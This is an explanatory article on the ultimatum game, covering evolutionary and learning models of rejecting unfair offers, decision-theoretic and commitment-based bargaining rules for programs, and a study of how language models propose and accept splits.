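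Rand and colleagues explain high thresholds and high offers differently. If mutation is rare, the population usually contains at most two strategies at once. Refusing a low offer then hurts the proposer more than the responder, which helps strict players if selection is weak. If mutation is common, a proposer meets responders with many different thresholds. If those thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an offer of *p* is accepted with probability *p* and earns the proposer *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest at *p* = ½.

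For some combinations of mutation and selection, the average offer was between 0.3 and 0.5 and the average threshold between 0.2 and 0.35, as in most experiments with people. In an experiment by the same researchers, people who were less certain how well others were doing made higher offers and had higher thresholds, while those who saw others behave inconsistently made higher offers but didn't have higher thresholds. These results fit the model, but the associations don't show how the habits evolved.

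### Why random mistakes aren't enough

Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that both models get their results mainly from the way they introduce mutations. New thresholds average half of the total, however low the existing ones are, so when most players have a threshold near zero, nearly every mutation raises it. Akdeniz and van Veelen reran both models with mutations that moved a player's old value only slightly up or down, and average offers and thresholds fell considerably. Rand and colleagues had also tried small mutations and reported similar results. The averages can indeed still reach human levels, but only if selection is much weaker.

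Weak selection makes it too easy to match the human averages. With no selection, offers and thresholds change at random and average ½ over time because ½ is the middle of the range. Strong selection brings them close to zero. A modeller can therefore get any average in between by choosing how strong selection is.

The simulations also fit the other evidence badly when selection is very weak. If mutation is rare, almost everyone has the same strategy at any one moment, but that strategy drifts across the whole range over time. The average offer is below the average threshold almost half the time. In experiments, by contrast, people in the same place differ a great deal, averages differ much less from place to place, and offers tend to be higher where responders demand more.

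Akdeniz and van Veelen's main objection is that if refusing never brings a benefit, zero should be the most common threshold and higher ones should be steadily rarer, because a lower threshold always does at least as well as a higher one. But when they pooled eight studies in which people stated their answers in advance, they found fewer thresholds below a quarter of the total than between a quarter and a half.

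In their own model, Rand and colleagues found that when selection wasn't too strong, the most common strategy (a pair of offer and threshold) had a threshold above zero. They took this as evidence that selection favours fairness. Akdeniz and van Veelen state that higher thresholds are rarer in this model too. The two groups may disagree partly because they count different things, since the most common pair need not contain the most common threshold.

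Perhaps people care only about money and simply make mistakes, with cheap mistakes being more common than expensive ones. Game theorists call the resulting equilibrium a quantal response equilibrium. In the version that treats each offer separately, a responder accepts an offer of *x* with probability

e^(λ*x*) / (e^(λ*x*) + 1),

where a higher λ means fewer mistakes. This is ½ for an offer of zero and more than ½ for any positive offer, whatever λ is. But the Californian students accepted $2 out of $10 only 27% of the time. Akdeniz and van Veelen found the same pattern in data pooled from 11 other studies, where people refused the lowest positive offers more often than they accepted them. Mistakes may explain some refusals, but people who care only about money wouldn't get a choice wrong more often than right.

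### Commitment

Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that rejecting must bring some benefit, which they think is most likely better offers for people committed to rejecting. Those people can get better offers even without a formal record of past deals. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite an experiment by van Leeuwen and colleagues in which people could predict with some success who would reject, without knowing the responders' reputations.

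In a rebuilt version of Nowak, Page and Sigmund's model, a proposer knows the responder's threshold with a fixed probability. His usual offer and the highest threshold he will match both evolve. As the probability rises from zero, responders' thresholds rise, because strict responders get better offers from proposers who know their thresholds. Proposers who don't know the threshold then have to offer more too, since they are more likely to meet a strict responder. One responder's strictness therefore helps others, including lenient ones whose thresholds the proposer doesn't know.

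The main weakness of this model is that the modeller decides how often proposers know the threshold. Strict responders want proposers to know it and lenient ones want to hide it, so this probability should evolve too. Akdeniz and van Veelen also dropped the rule that *p* + *q* can't exceed 1, and when proposers always know the threshold, responders can demand almost everything. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect real demands to stay below half because proposers find it easier to commit than responders do, but the model doesn't include this difference. The abstract of the published version, *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (2023), claims only that the evidence doesn't rule out commitment, which is a more modest and better-supported claim.

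They also doubt that people evolved inequality aversion in other situations and bring it to this game. Most models of those situations produce altruism, or sometimes spite, but not a dislike of inequality. Commitment is a better explanation for the finding that people refuse less when the proposer wasn't responsible for the unequal offer, since refusing then does little to discourage such offers.

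### Second chances and small groups

Refusing can also benefit a responder if the same pair may play again. In Ichinose and Sayama's model, players' offers and thresholds vary randomly around the values they inherit. This variation alone raises offers, because proposers need a safety margin, but it doesn't affect thresholds. If a refusal leads to another round with a probability of about 0.8 or more, thresholds rise too, because a responder can wait for a better offer.

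Rejecting low offers may also benefit a responder who competes with others in a small group. Suppose she cares how much she has compared with the average of the other *N* − 1 members. If she accepts a share *y*, she gains *y*, and the proposer's gain raises the others' average by (1 − *y*)/(*N* − 1). She gains on the others only if *y* is more than 1/*N*. She should therefore refuse offers below 20% in a group of five, but only those below 1% in a group of 100, so competition can't explain much rejection in large groups.

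Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, combined groups with a limit on how fast players can reproduce. They criticize the weak-selection models for not explaining why selection would be weak on something as important as dividing resources. In their model, a player needs a certain amount of resources to have a child and, like human parents, must wait a minimum time after the previous child. A proposer can save surplus resources but can't use them to shorten the wait.

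The table compares their simulations, which began with random strategies, with averages from experiments on people. The gap is the average offer minus the average threshold.

| | Average offer | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| People in experiments | 0.415 | 0.144 |
| One large population, with or without a waiting time | about 0.2 | about 0.09 |
| Groups without a waiting time | about 0.3 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
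| Groups with a waiting time | about 0.4 or more | 0.16 to 0.2 |

Neither the groups nor the waiting time was enough alone. With both, the simulations also produced a spread of thresholds similar to that found in people, although players knew nothing about each other's past. If refusal must bring a benefit to explain that spread, the benefit here came from something other than reputation, perhaps from holding back competitors in the same group. The result also depended on the starting point. When everyone began by offering and demanding nothing, average offers rose above 0.4 in some runs, but with groups of up to 100, several runs stayed at about 0.3 and one at 0.2.

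### Programs that learn by trial and error

A program that learns from reward can develop a habit of rejecting offers without evolution. Zhong, Wu and Kimbrough (2002), in *Cooperative Agent Systems*, had two such programs play each other repeatedly. Neither had a memory of the previous game.

With 63 units to divide, the proposer ended up offering fewer than 10, though the amount varied from run to run. The responder learned to accept. In one run, it refused an offer of 1 in the third game, before it had learned anything about that offer, and by the 500th game the proposer was offering 3. Early refusals like this may explain why the final offer varied, because a proposer that has earned nothing from offering 1 will seldom try it again, even when the responder would now accept it.

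When the responder always refused anything below 40 out of 100, the proposer learned to offer 40. When the minimum rotated between 40, 50 and 60, the proposer settled on 60, because it had no memory and so couldn't follow the pattern. Against a learning proposer, a responder that keeps to a fixed threshold does better than one that learns to accept whatever it is offered, provided they play often enough for the proposer to learn.

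Zhong and colleagues then gave both programs a memory of the last move, and within 2,000 games offers settled at 55 or 56 out of 100. This strategy was partly built in, because the researchers had the responder set its threshold to the last offer it accepted, so it refused any lower offer. They couldn't explain why offers settled there instead of at 50.

They also mixed learning programs with programs that followed a fixed rule of demanding at least 30, 50 or 70. The programs that demanded 50 gradually replaced the other fixed ones, and the learning programs came to play fairly too. Fairness was an advantage partly because of which other programs were playing, so a learning program trained in a different population might have learned to play differently.

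### When a group must approve

In the multiplayer ultimatum game that Santos and colleagues have studied, a group of responders has to approve an offer. Suppose a proposer divides $40 with three responders and must offer each of them the same amount. The least they will accept is $2, $4 and $8 respectively. If one yes is enough, he can offer $2 each and keep $34. If he needs a majority, he has to offer $4 each and keeps $28. If all three must agree, he has to offer $8 each and keeps $16. Requiring more votes raises the offer to every responder, even though the minimum each will accept stays the same.

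The voting rule also affects how much a learning responder can learn from its own answers. Suppose each of the other two responders accepts with a probability of 0.9. Under majority rule, a responder's answer matters only if the other two disagree, which happens 18% of the time. In the other games it gets the same reward whether it accepts or refuses, so it learns only slowly that refusing costs money. If all three must agree, its answer matters whenever the other two accept, which happens 81% of the time, so it should learn to accept much sooner.

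Under a unanimity rule, responder programs therefore learn to accept low offers faster, which pushes offers down, but any remaining refusal blocks the offer, which pushes offers up. If each of three responders independently accepts with a probability of 0.9, an offer passes 97% of the time under majority rule and 73% under unanimity. Whether offers end up higher depends partly on how often responders still refuse at random after learning.

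## Rejection as a policy among agents that can predict each other

A reputation lets proposers guess how a responder will answer. If the responder is a computer program whose code the proposer can read, he can find out by running it on every possible offer before he makes one, so the program's rule for answering affects what he offers. Refusing some offers can then earn the responder more, even in a single game between players who care only about money. But the same reasoning also supports refusing everything below $9.

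### A rule that comes before the offer

Suppose two programs divide $10 in whole dollars. The proposer's program copies the responder's, tests the copy on each offer from $0 to $10, and makes the offer that lets the proposer keep the most money. If the copy accepts any offer of $1 or more but rejects $0, the proposer offers $1 and keeps $9. If the copy rejects everything below $9, the proposer can keep at most $1, so it offers $9.

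Under subgame perfection, the threat to refuse $8 isn't credible. But this program can't depart from its rule when the offer arrives, so its designer has in effect moved first. This reverses the roles: the responder's rule is now the ultimatum, and the proposer can only meet it or get nothing.

### What three decision theories recommend

It is less clear what a responder should do if she faces an offer of $1 and hasn't bound herself in advance. Three theories of rational choice give different reasons for her answer.

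Under causal decision theory, the responder should choose the act with the best effects. Refusing can't change an offer the proposer has already made, so she should take the dollar.

Under evidential decision theory, she chooses the act that would be the best news about her payoff. If she didn't yet know the offer, learning that she refuses low offers might be good news, because proposers offer more to people who do. But she has already seen the $1, so refusing it would only be evidence that she will get nothing. She again takes the dollar, and a proposer who can predict this offers her no more.

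Logical decision theory is a newer family of theories in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a rule that others may also be running. If the proposer tested a copy of the responder's rule, the rule's response to $1 affected both the offer and her reply. Some versions are "updateless", meaning the agent judges its rule as if it hadn't yet seen the offer. A responder who follows such a version refuses $1 even after it has been offered. She loses the dollar, but proposers who can predict her refusal will rarely offer so little.

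The argument depends on how well the proposer can predict the responder. If a stranger who knows nothing about her offers $1, refusing costs her a dollar and has no influence on the offer. A causal decision theorist doesn't have to settle for $1 every time either. If she can commit to a rule before the proposer examines her, she has good causal reasons to choose a strict one. She and the logical decision theorist disagree about what to do if she never made that commitment.

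Logical decision theory doesn't settle how much a responder should demand either. If the proposer makes whatever offer is best for him given the responder's rule, the responder earns the most by refusing everything below $9. Nobody has formally derived what two logical decision theorists would do against each other.

### The race to commit

The proposer can commit in the same way. His program could offer $1 whatever the responder's code contains, and a responder that reads this program does best to accept. If both sides commit to demanding $9 of the $10, they get nothing. Each wants its own demand to be fixed and the other side to adapt, so both have a reason to commit as early as possible.

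Committing earlier in time may not be enough. An agent that can foresee a commitment can respond before the other side makes it, or decide to always ignore it, and the other side can foresee that too.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how this can go wrong even if both programs can read each other's code. Two AI assistants try to agree on a time for their owners to meet. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0.

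Suppose each owner expects the other to send a flexible program, one that insists on its favourite slot unless it finds that its counterpart will never budge. The best reply is a program that never budges, so both owners send one and the meeting doesn't take place. Each owner reasoned correctly from a false belief about what the other would send.

A proposer can defend against a demand for $9 by meeting it only some of the time. If he offers $9 with a probability of 55%, and otherwise makes an offer that the responder refuses, she expects $4.95, so she would have done better with a rule that asked for $5. This defence costs the proposer 45 cents, because he expects 55 cents instead of the dollar he would get by always giving in.

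This defence makes sense only against a demand that exists because somebody expected others to give in to it. A farmer doesn't leave part of the harvest to rot because the field yielded less than a fair return on his work, since nobody set the yield to influence him. But a responder who needs $8 to clear a debt, and has no use for less, may have the same threshold as one who is bluffing.

Strategic demands can be hard to tell apart from other demands, and people who make them have a reason to disguise them. A company can disguise a strategic demand by sending a clerk who has no authority to change the terms.

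### Yudkowsky's proposal

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who also writes on decision theory, suggests a way to resist unfair offers without refusing all of them. It considers two programs that play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. Each gets 12 points if they always cooperate and 8 if they never do. One program proposes to defect in a single round while the other cooperates throughout, which would give the proposer 14 points and the other 9. Accepting would earn the other program one point more than it would get with no cooperation, but a program that accepts such deals will be offered nothing better.

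Yudkowsky's principle is to accept a deal that seems unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. Suppose program A thinks 12 each is fair, while program B thinks it should get 13 and A should get 11. A can safely accept a deal that gives A 10 and B 11. B then gets less than the 12 it could have had, so it gains nothing by claiming a different standard, and both do better than the 8 they would get without a deal.

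The basic ultimatum game has no such intermediate deals, because the responder can only say yes or no. She can create them by answering at random. Yudkowsky put this version in a novel, and *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates it for $10. The responder always accepts an offer that she considers fair, say $5. If the proposer offers a smaller amount *y*, she accepts with a probability slightly below

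5 / (10 − *y*).

An offer of $4 leaves the proposer $6 if the responder accepts. She accepts it slightly less than 5/6 of the time, so that his average payoff is slightly less than $5. She chooses how much less, and in the table, each dollar by which his offer falls below $5 lowers his average payoff by 2 cents.

| Offer | Chance that she accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
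| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.96 | $2.13 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.94 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.92 | $0.55 |

The aim is to take away the proposer's profit from a low offer without punishing him further. This matters if the offer was honest. Suppose he believes a 6:4 split in his favour is fair, perhaps because he thinks proposing is harder work, and he offers everyone $4. The next table compares three responders and shows what each gets from an opportunist who knows her rule and makes the offer that earns him the most.

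| Responder's rule | Honest proposer expects | Responder expects from him | Responder gets from an opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything from $1 up | $6.00 | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| Accept only $5 or more | $0 | $0 | $5.00 |
| Accept $4 with a probability of 83%, and so on | $4.98 | $3.32 | $5.00 |

The best rule depends on whom she expects to meet. If half of all proposers are honest in this sense and half are opportunists, she averages $2.50 whether she accepts everything or uses the fixed threshold, and $4.16 with Yudkowsky's rule. His rule beats the fixed threshold whenever there are any honest proposers, but accepting everything earns the most if more than about 85% of proposers are honest.

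The honest proposer could earn 2 cents more by offering $5, but he doesn't because he has the same worry as the responder. If he raised his offer every time someone claimed a higher standard of fairness, people would have a reason to claim one.

Yudkowsky's rule accepts every offer at or above the fair one, because refusing generous offers wastes money and gains the responder nothing. Suppose she instead published a greedier rule, accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share she is offered. The proposer would then do best to offer two-thirds, or $6.67, but she would accept that only four times in nine. She would average $2.96 and he would average $1.48.

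### What the rule depends on

A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objects that a fixed threshold of $5 works just as well as random acceptance if proposers are purely selfish, know the responder's rule and make no mistakes. The commenter adds that random acceptance might encourage optimists to make a low offer in the hope that it gets accepted. Both points are correct. Randomizing helps only when players honestly disagree about what is fair or make mistakes. If one side puts the fair amount at $5 and the other at $4.99, two players with fixed thresholds lose the whole $10 over a difference of one cent.

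The proposer must also know the rule before he makes his offer and believe that the responder will follow it. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use the method in a workplace. The writer, who ran a risk team at a financial technology company, told their boss in advance how likely they were to stay after each possible performance rating. The probability was 100% after the top rating, 90% after an average one, and 50% if the company put them on an improvement plan. After receiving an average rating, the writer rolled a six on a ten-sided die and stayed.

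The boss never saw the roll, and had turned down an offer to make the random number verifiable. Someone who would rather keep the job has good reason to ignore a bad roll, so among people the rule has the same credibility problem as any other plan to refuse. A program is easier to believe than a person if the proposer can read its code and check that this is the code that will run.

Lenient responders can make low offers profitable if the proposer can't tell them from the others, because his expected earnings depend on how often responders accept on average. Suppose 20% of responders accept anything and the rest follow the table. Offering $1 then earns him an average of 0.2 × $9 + 0.8 × $4.92 = $5.74, which is more than the $5 he would get from an even split. To remove his profit, the stricter responders would have to accept $1 less than 44% of the time, and $4 less than 79% of the time.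 The Californian students accepted $4 offers about as often as Yudkowsky's rule allows, but they refused lower offers more often than it requires. They accepted $3 offers only 45% of the time, when a 71% acceptance rate would have been low enough to make those offers unprofitable.

A refusal must also cost the proposer the money he would have kept. If he can take the same $10 to another responder with the same rule, the chance that one of the two accepts an offer of $4 rises to 97%, and he expects to keep $5.83 on average. Yudkowsky himself says that the responder has to take the proposer's alternatives into account.

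His attitude to risk also matters. If his utility is the square root of his money, as the responder's was in the $100 example, he dislikes gambling, and she could accept $4 up to 91% of the time without making that offer attractive to him. If he enjoys gambling, 83% may be too high. She should do the calculation in terms of his utility, which she may not know.

Finally, she has to decide what is fair. In 2013 Yudkowsky assumed a "magical" solution to this problem, because the numbers in a game don't show how to compare two players' utilities. For splitting $10, he later suggested the Shapley value, which gives each player the average of what they add by joining first and by joining second. Neither player can earn anything alone, so each adds $0 by joining first and $10 by joining second, which averages to $5.

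An equal split is also stable in the sense that, if everybody else treats $5 as fair, a responder does worse by departing from it. If she insists on $6, proposers meet her demand less than 5/6 of the time, so she averages less than $5. If she is content with $4, she gets $4. But departing from the standard would also leave her worse off in a society that agreed on $7 for the responder. People therefore have a reason to keep to whatever standard they share, but this doesn't make one shared standard preferable to another. They may settle on an equal split only because it is the easiest standard for two strangers to think of.

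### Whether refusing is itself a threat

People who recommend rejecting unfair offers often also recommend never giving in to threats, since giving in encourages more of them. In July 2026, readers of Yudkowsky's work discussed an apparent contradiction between these recommendations online. Imagine a proposer who plans to offer $1, simply because he wants to keep $9. The responder tells him that if he offers less than $5, she will make sure they both get nothing. Doing so would hurt her too, and she says it only to change his behaviour. That looks like a threat, so if he never gives in to threats, he should ignore it.

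One reply is to define a threat as an attempt to get more than one's fair share. Insisting on $9 would then be a threat, but insisting on $5 would not. This matches how people use the word, but we can't tell which demands are threats without knowing what is fair.

Another reply is to define a threat relative to a default, which is what would have happened if neither side had tried to influence the other. The default here isn't obvious. If it is no deal, the responder is only declining to help the proposer earn money, but if it is the $1 offer she would otherwise have accepted, she is threatening him. The participants knew of no satisfactory formal definition.

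It may be better to admit that the responder is making a threat and that some threats are reasonable. The policies described above don't depend on who is threatening whom. A responder who thinks $5 is fair lowers her chance of accepting $4, and a proposer who thinks $5 is fair lowers his chance of agreeing to a demand for $9. Both calculate that chance using the fair amount and the other side's payoff. The dispute about threats is therefore largely a dispute about fairness.

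In 2024 Mikhail Samin extended the rule to threats in general. His main example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. If both swerve, they each get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, they crash and each get −100. Samin considers it fair to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver 2 on average.

If one driver has visibly committed to going straight, the other should swerve with a probability of 97%. The committed driver then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than 2, so committing left that driver worse off. The driver who follows the rule expects −3.97, which is far better than the −100 from never swerving but worse than the −1 from always swerving. Deterrence therefore lowers that driver's expected payoff by about 3, which is worthwhile only if it prevents enough threats.

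The right probability of swerving depends on how much the driver making the threat would lose in a crash. If that driver would lose only 10, and the other driver swerved 97% of the time, the threatening driver would get 4.55 on average and the threat would have worked. The probability would have to be below 80% for the threat to fail. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in at all, which could be disastrous if the other driver's brakes have simply failed.

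He also accepts an important exception. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments is protecting its own interests and would do so whether or not this frightened other borrowers, so ignoring its warning wouldn't stop it.

Critics doubt that such rules would end threats between clever agents. The target wants a fixed policy so that nobody gains by threatening it, but the threatener also wants one so that targets give in. The problem looks the same from both sides, so something else has to determine which side prevails. Potential victims may work together, for example, which would favour the targets, but other asymmetries may favour the threateners.

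### Armstrong's impossibility result

Yudkowsky's rule wastes money whenever the players disagree about fairness. With an offer of $4, their expected total is $8.30 instead of $10. An earlier result by Stuart Armstrong suggests that some such waste is hard to avoid. Suppose two players report their utilities to a procedure that chooses an outcome for them. If the procedure never wastes anything and treats the players alike whenever their situations are symmetrical, in at least one situation a player gains by lying.

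His proof compares two situations. In each, Ann and Bob have five options, and the procedure may also choose a lottery over them. Ann's utility is listed first.

| Option | True utilities, first situation | True utilities, second situation | Reported utilities in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.95, 0.4 |
| C | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| D | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
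| E | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 |

If both are honest, the procedure must choose B in the first situation, which gives each 0.95, and E in the second, which gives each 0.55. These are the only choices that are both symmetrical and free of waste.

Suppose that Bob lies about B in the first situation, and that Ann lies about B and D in the second. The procedure receives the same reports in both situations, so it must make the same choice. On those reports, the only choices that waste nothing are B, a lottery between A and B, and a lottery between B and C. If the procedure gives A any chance, Bob gains by lying in the first situation, because he really gets 0.95 from B and 1 from A. If it gives A no chance, Ann gains by lying in the second, because she really gets at least 0.6 instead of 0.55.

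This shows that lying sometimes benefits the liar, but not how much. Armstrong's *Lying in negotiations* makes the stronger claim that a liar who knows an honest partner's utilities can pretend to be any other possible person and get the result the procedure would have chosen for that person and the partner. Suppose two players use the Nash solution to divide $10. If the proposer convincingly claims that having no deal is worth $8 to him, the solution gives him that $8 plus half of the remaining $2, for a total of $9.

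Armstrong found one kind of procedure that resists lying. A randomly chosen player decides everything, so nobody gains by misreporting what they want. But this procedure loses much of what the players could gain from a compromise. In the $100 example, a coin toss for the whole sum is worth 50 to the proposer and 5 to the responder, while the Nash solution is worth 66.67 and 5.77. His other remedies are to find out what the partner really values (for instance by inspecting its code), to hide one's own utility, or to deal with many partners at once, since it is hard to invent a single lie that works on all of them.

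Armstrong also answered Yudkowsky's 2013 post with an alternative, in which each player states a fair division and receives what the other considers fair for them. If the responder thinks 5:5 is fair and the proposer thinks 6:4, the proposer gets $5, the responder gets $4, and they throw away the remaining dollar. Both do better than the $4.98 and $3.32 they expect under Yudkowsky's rule. Exaggerating doesn't help, because a player's claim affects only what the other player gets.

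For the same reason, being honest doesn't help either. Commenters on the post objected that a player could cut the other's share, out of spite or by accident, without losing anything. A player could even threaten to do so. Yudkowsky's rule penalizes a player for every step away from the other's standard, and a very small penalty may be enough. One commenter described Armstrong's method as a special case of Yudkowsky's in which the penalty is zero, and thought that perfectly informed agents would end up very close to it. A larger penalty seems safer when there is less trust or more noise.

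The basic ultimatum game doesn't let players throw a dollar away. They could get the same averages by agreeing on a split of $5.56 and $4.44 and carrying it out nine times in ten, but players who can agree on that have already settled most of their dispute.

### The ROSE value

Yudkowsky's rule needs a separate standard of fairness, and some standards reward threats. Suppose Bob enjoys loud music, which is worth $40 to him and costs his neighbour Ann $60. Quiet music is worth $30 to him and costs her nothing. Their combined payoff is higher if he plays it quietly, so Ann should pay him something to do so. One traditional method starts from the most damaging conflict the two could have and splits the gain from avoiding it equally. If Bob buys a siren that would cost Ann another $1,000 if he used it, then under this method she pays him $535 to play his music quietly.

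The ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction"), from 2022, is an attempt to find a standard that doesn't reward Bob for having the siren. In this example, Bob could get $40 without Ann's cooperation, so she pays him $10 to make up for the quieter music. The siren doesn't change that payment, because using it wouldn't bring him more than $40.

When both players have real choices, the method uses an imaginary coin flip to decide who goes first. The first player picks a plan and pays the other just enough to go along with it. The second player then proposes whatever is best for the two of them together, guarantees the first player the same profit, and keeps the rest. A player's ROSE value is the average of what they get in the two orders. If two players must agree on how to divide $10, whoever goes first can claim all of it, so each has a value of $5.

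The ROSE value is known to resist only some kinds of threat. Bob earns nothing from a siren that does the same harm whatever Ann does. He can still earn something from one that does harm only when she refuses to favour him, although his profit is proportional to what he gets out of the threat, not to the damage it could do. The method also assumes that the players can pay each other. Without a common currency, a bargaining problem can have several ROSE solutions, and the players could disagree about which to use. The ROSE value offers a reason for choosing $5, but it can prevent a rejection only if both agents adopt it.

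### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask how much loss programs can avoid when their demands clash, without settling which division is fair. They build on the idea of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the players' plans that leaves nobody worse off, whatever the original plans were. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory might instead draw lots for it, with each side's chance equal to its chance of winning the war.

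In their simplest version, each player keeps the program it would have used anyway and adds a procedure for renegotiating:

1. Check whether the other program has such a procedure too. If it doesn't, play as originally planned.
2. Work out what the two original programs would do against each other.
3. If that result is wasteful and both programs name the same improvement on it, play the improvement. Otherwise, keep the original result.

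In the scheduling example, the owners of two stubborn programs would fail to meet and get 0 each. If both programs name the third slot as an improvement, the owners meet in that slot and get 1 each. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that being willing to renegotiate doesn't weaken the original demand, provided that the owners are certain that other programs won't treat theirs worse for containing the renegotiation procedure.

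The programs could still choose different improvements, which would bring the original problem back. In the full version, each program therefore specifies a set of improvements it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program's code. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks a result from the overlap. Under similar assumptions, each player is willing to include results that give the other no more than the *worst* payoff the other could get from any efficient (Pareto-optimal) outcome. Including these results doesn't reward the other player for demanding more. Both players are then guaranteed at least their own worst efficient payoff, which is 1 in the scheduling example.

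These results assume that programs can read each other's code exactly, can recognize the renegotiation procedure, and are submitted at the same time. The owners must also be willing to let programs play for them, and must prefer to renegotiate when they expect to do equally well either way. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave relaxing the assumptions about reading code and letting programs play to later work, though they suggest that laws or automated contracts that take effect only if others adopt matching terms could work similarly.

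The guarantee is also worth nothing in the ultimatum game, where each player's worst efficient payoff is zero because giving the whole $10 to the other player is efficient. If the rules allowed only divisions that gave each side at least $3, both would be guaranteed at least $3. Without such a limit, two programs that each insist on $9 may end up with nothing, even if both can renegotiate.

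## What language models offer and accept

Researchers find out how a language model plays by asking it many times. A proposer can't tell from the model's code which offers it will accept, because its answers depend on billions of numbers set during training and on how the question is worded.

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models to propose splits of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 in the ultimatum game. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI, which makes 16 versions of the question. The researchers put each version to each model about 50 times (100 in the early runs), always in a fresh conversation, and threw out answers in which the two shares didn't add up to the total. They also asked each model for the lowest share a responder should accept, again varying the total and who was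 on each side.

The table shows the averages over all versions. The last two columns give the change, in percentage points, when the total is ten times larger. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-5 mini.

| Model | Average offer | Average threshold | Change in offer | Change in threshold |
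|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | none | none |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 23.2% | 11.8% | +5.7 | −5.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (32) | 33.1% | 16.5% | −5.1 | −6.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 44.1% | 10.0% | −9.3 | +2.7 |
| Mistral (7) | 62.3% | 46.7% | −5.5 | none |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 67.9% | 36.3% | −13.2 | −4.9 |

Araujo and Uhlig describe three patterns in the models' answers. In "Spock mode", named after the logical character in *Star Trek*, a model offers very little and accepts almost anything, as subgame perfection predicts for selfish players. In "human mode", it offers close to half and refuses low offers. In "altruistic mode", it gives away considerably more than half, which people seldom do. GPT-5 mini comes closest to the selfish prediction, and the small Llama is the most generous. But the same model can switch patterns when the question changes, so the patterns describe individual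 answers better than whole models.

### Who is playing, and for how much

The large Llama's average offer of 44% is close to the human average of about 40%, but the model's individual offers include very high and very low ones. It offers about 72 percentage points less when it advises a person than when it plays for itself. By Araujo and Uhlig's estimates for a total of $10, when it plays for itself it offers another AI practically everything and a person about 80%. When it advises someone, it recommends offering about 10% to an AI and 25% to a person, which is about 91 and 55 points less, respectively.

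Perhaps the model is trying to help whoever it is talking to. A person who asks for advice wants to keep the money, whereas a model playing for itself has no use for it. This doesn't explain the other models, though. Mistral offers about as much when playing for itself as it recommends to others. The models also differ in how they treat human responders. On average, DeepSeek offers people 27 points more than it offers AIs, while Gemma offers people 24 points less.

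*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) warns that average behaviour in a bargaining game doesn't show whether a model has a preference or isn't responding to the situation. The large Llama's average also hides a very strong response to one detail of the question.

The effect of the total is just as uneven. Four of the six models offer a smaller share when there is more to divide, which looks like a move towards the selfish prediction. Nearly all of DeepSeek's fall comes from games it plays for itself against another AI, where its estimated offer drops from 54% of $10 to 6% of $10,000. It offers a person half and advises a person facing an AI to offer 10%, whatever the total. By contrast, when Gemma advises a person facing an AI, its estimated offer rises from about nothing at $10 to 86% at $10,000.

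The total and the players together account for 94% of the variation in DeepSeek's offers and at least 84% for Gemma and both Llamas, but only 29% for GPT-5 mini and 14% for Mistral. Although Gemma's advice is predictable, it is hard to think of a theory of bargaining that would support it.

Thresholds also depend on who is playing. The small Llama rejects anything below half in three of the four pairings, but accepts much less when it plays for itself against another AI. Mistral's threshold is about half in all four, though its answers vary a lot.

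### How much money the models give up

Araujo and Uhlig also calculate how much a proposer loses by making a poor offer. They assume that the responder has a fixed threshold, so the most the proposer can keep is the total minus that threshold. The forgone payoff is

(the most he could keep − what he does keep) / (the most he could keep).

The acceptance threshold for human responders is set at 25%, so a proposer dividing $100 could keep up to $75. If he offers $50, he gives up a third of that $75. If he offers $68, as the small Llama does on average, he gives up 57% of it. If he offers $20, the responder refuses and he gets nothing.

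For AI responders, the threshold is the average minimum that the same model stated in the responder's role. DeepSeek's answers contradict each other: it advises people to offer an AI 10%, but when it plays an AI responding to a human, its threshold is about 27% of $10 and about 13% of $10,000. These 10% offers would therefore all be rejected, so the forgone payoff is 100%.

When GPT-5 mini plays for itself, it forgoes about 8% against an AI and 60% against a person. It offers people about 18% on average, which is more than it offers AIs but usually not enough to reach the assumed threshold. When it advises people facing an AI, the loss is 96%, although its offers and stated thresholds both average less than 1%. This measure exaggerates small mismatches, because an offer of nothing counts as a complete failure even if the threshold is a fraction of a percent.

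The 25% threshold is a strong assumption, because real responders differ and the proposer doesn't know which kind he faces. A proposer facing the Californian students did best by offering half, yet by Araujo and Uhlig's method he would lose a third of his possible payoff. Their conclusion that the models don't maximize the proposer's payoff is better supported for offers far above half, which waste money whether or not all responders share the 25% threshold, and for very low offers to people.

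### Caution or helpfulness

The models also had to give reasons. The reasons for the most generous offers were mostly about the risk of rejection: the responder's wishes are unknown and a refusal would leave both players with nothing, so it is safest to give more. Mistral used this argument when it advised a person to keep $1 and offer an AI $9.

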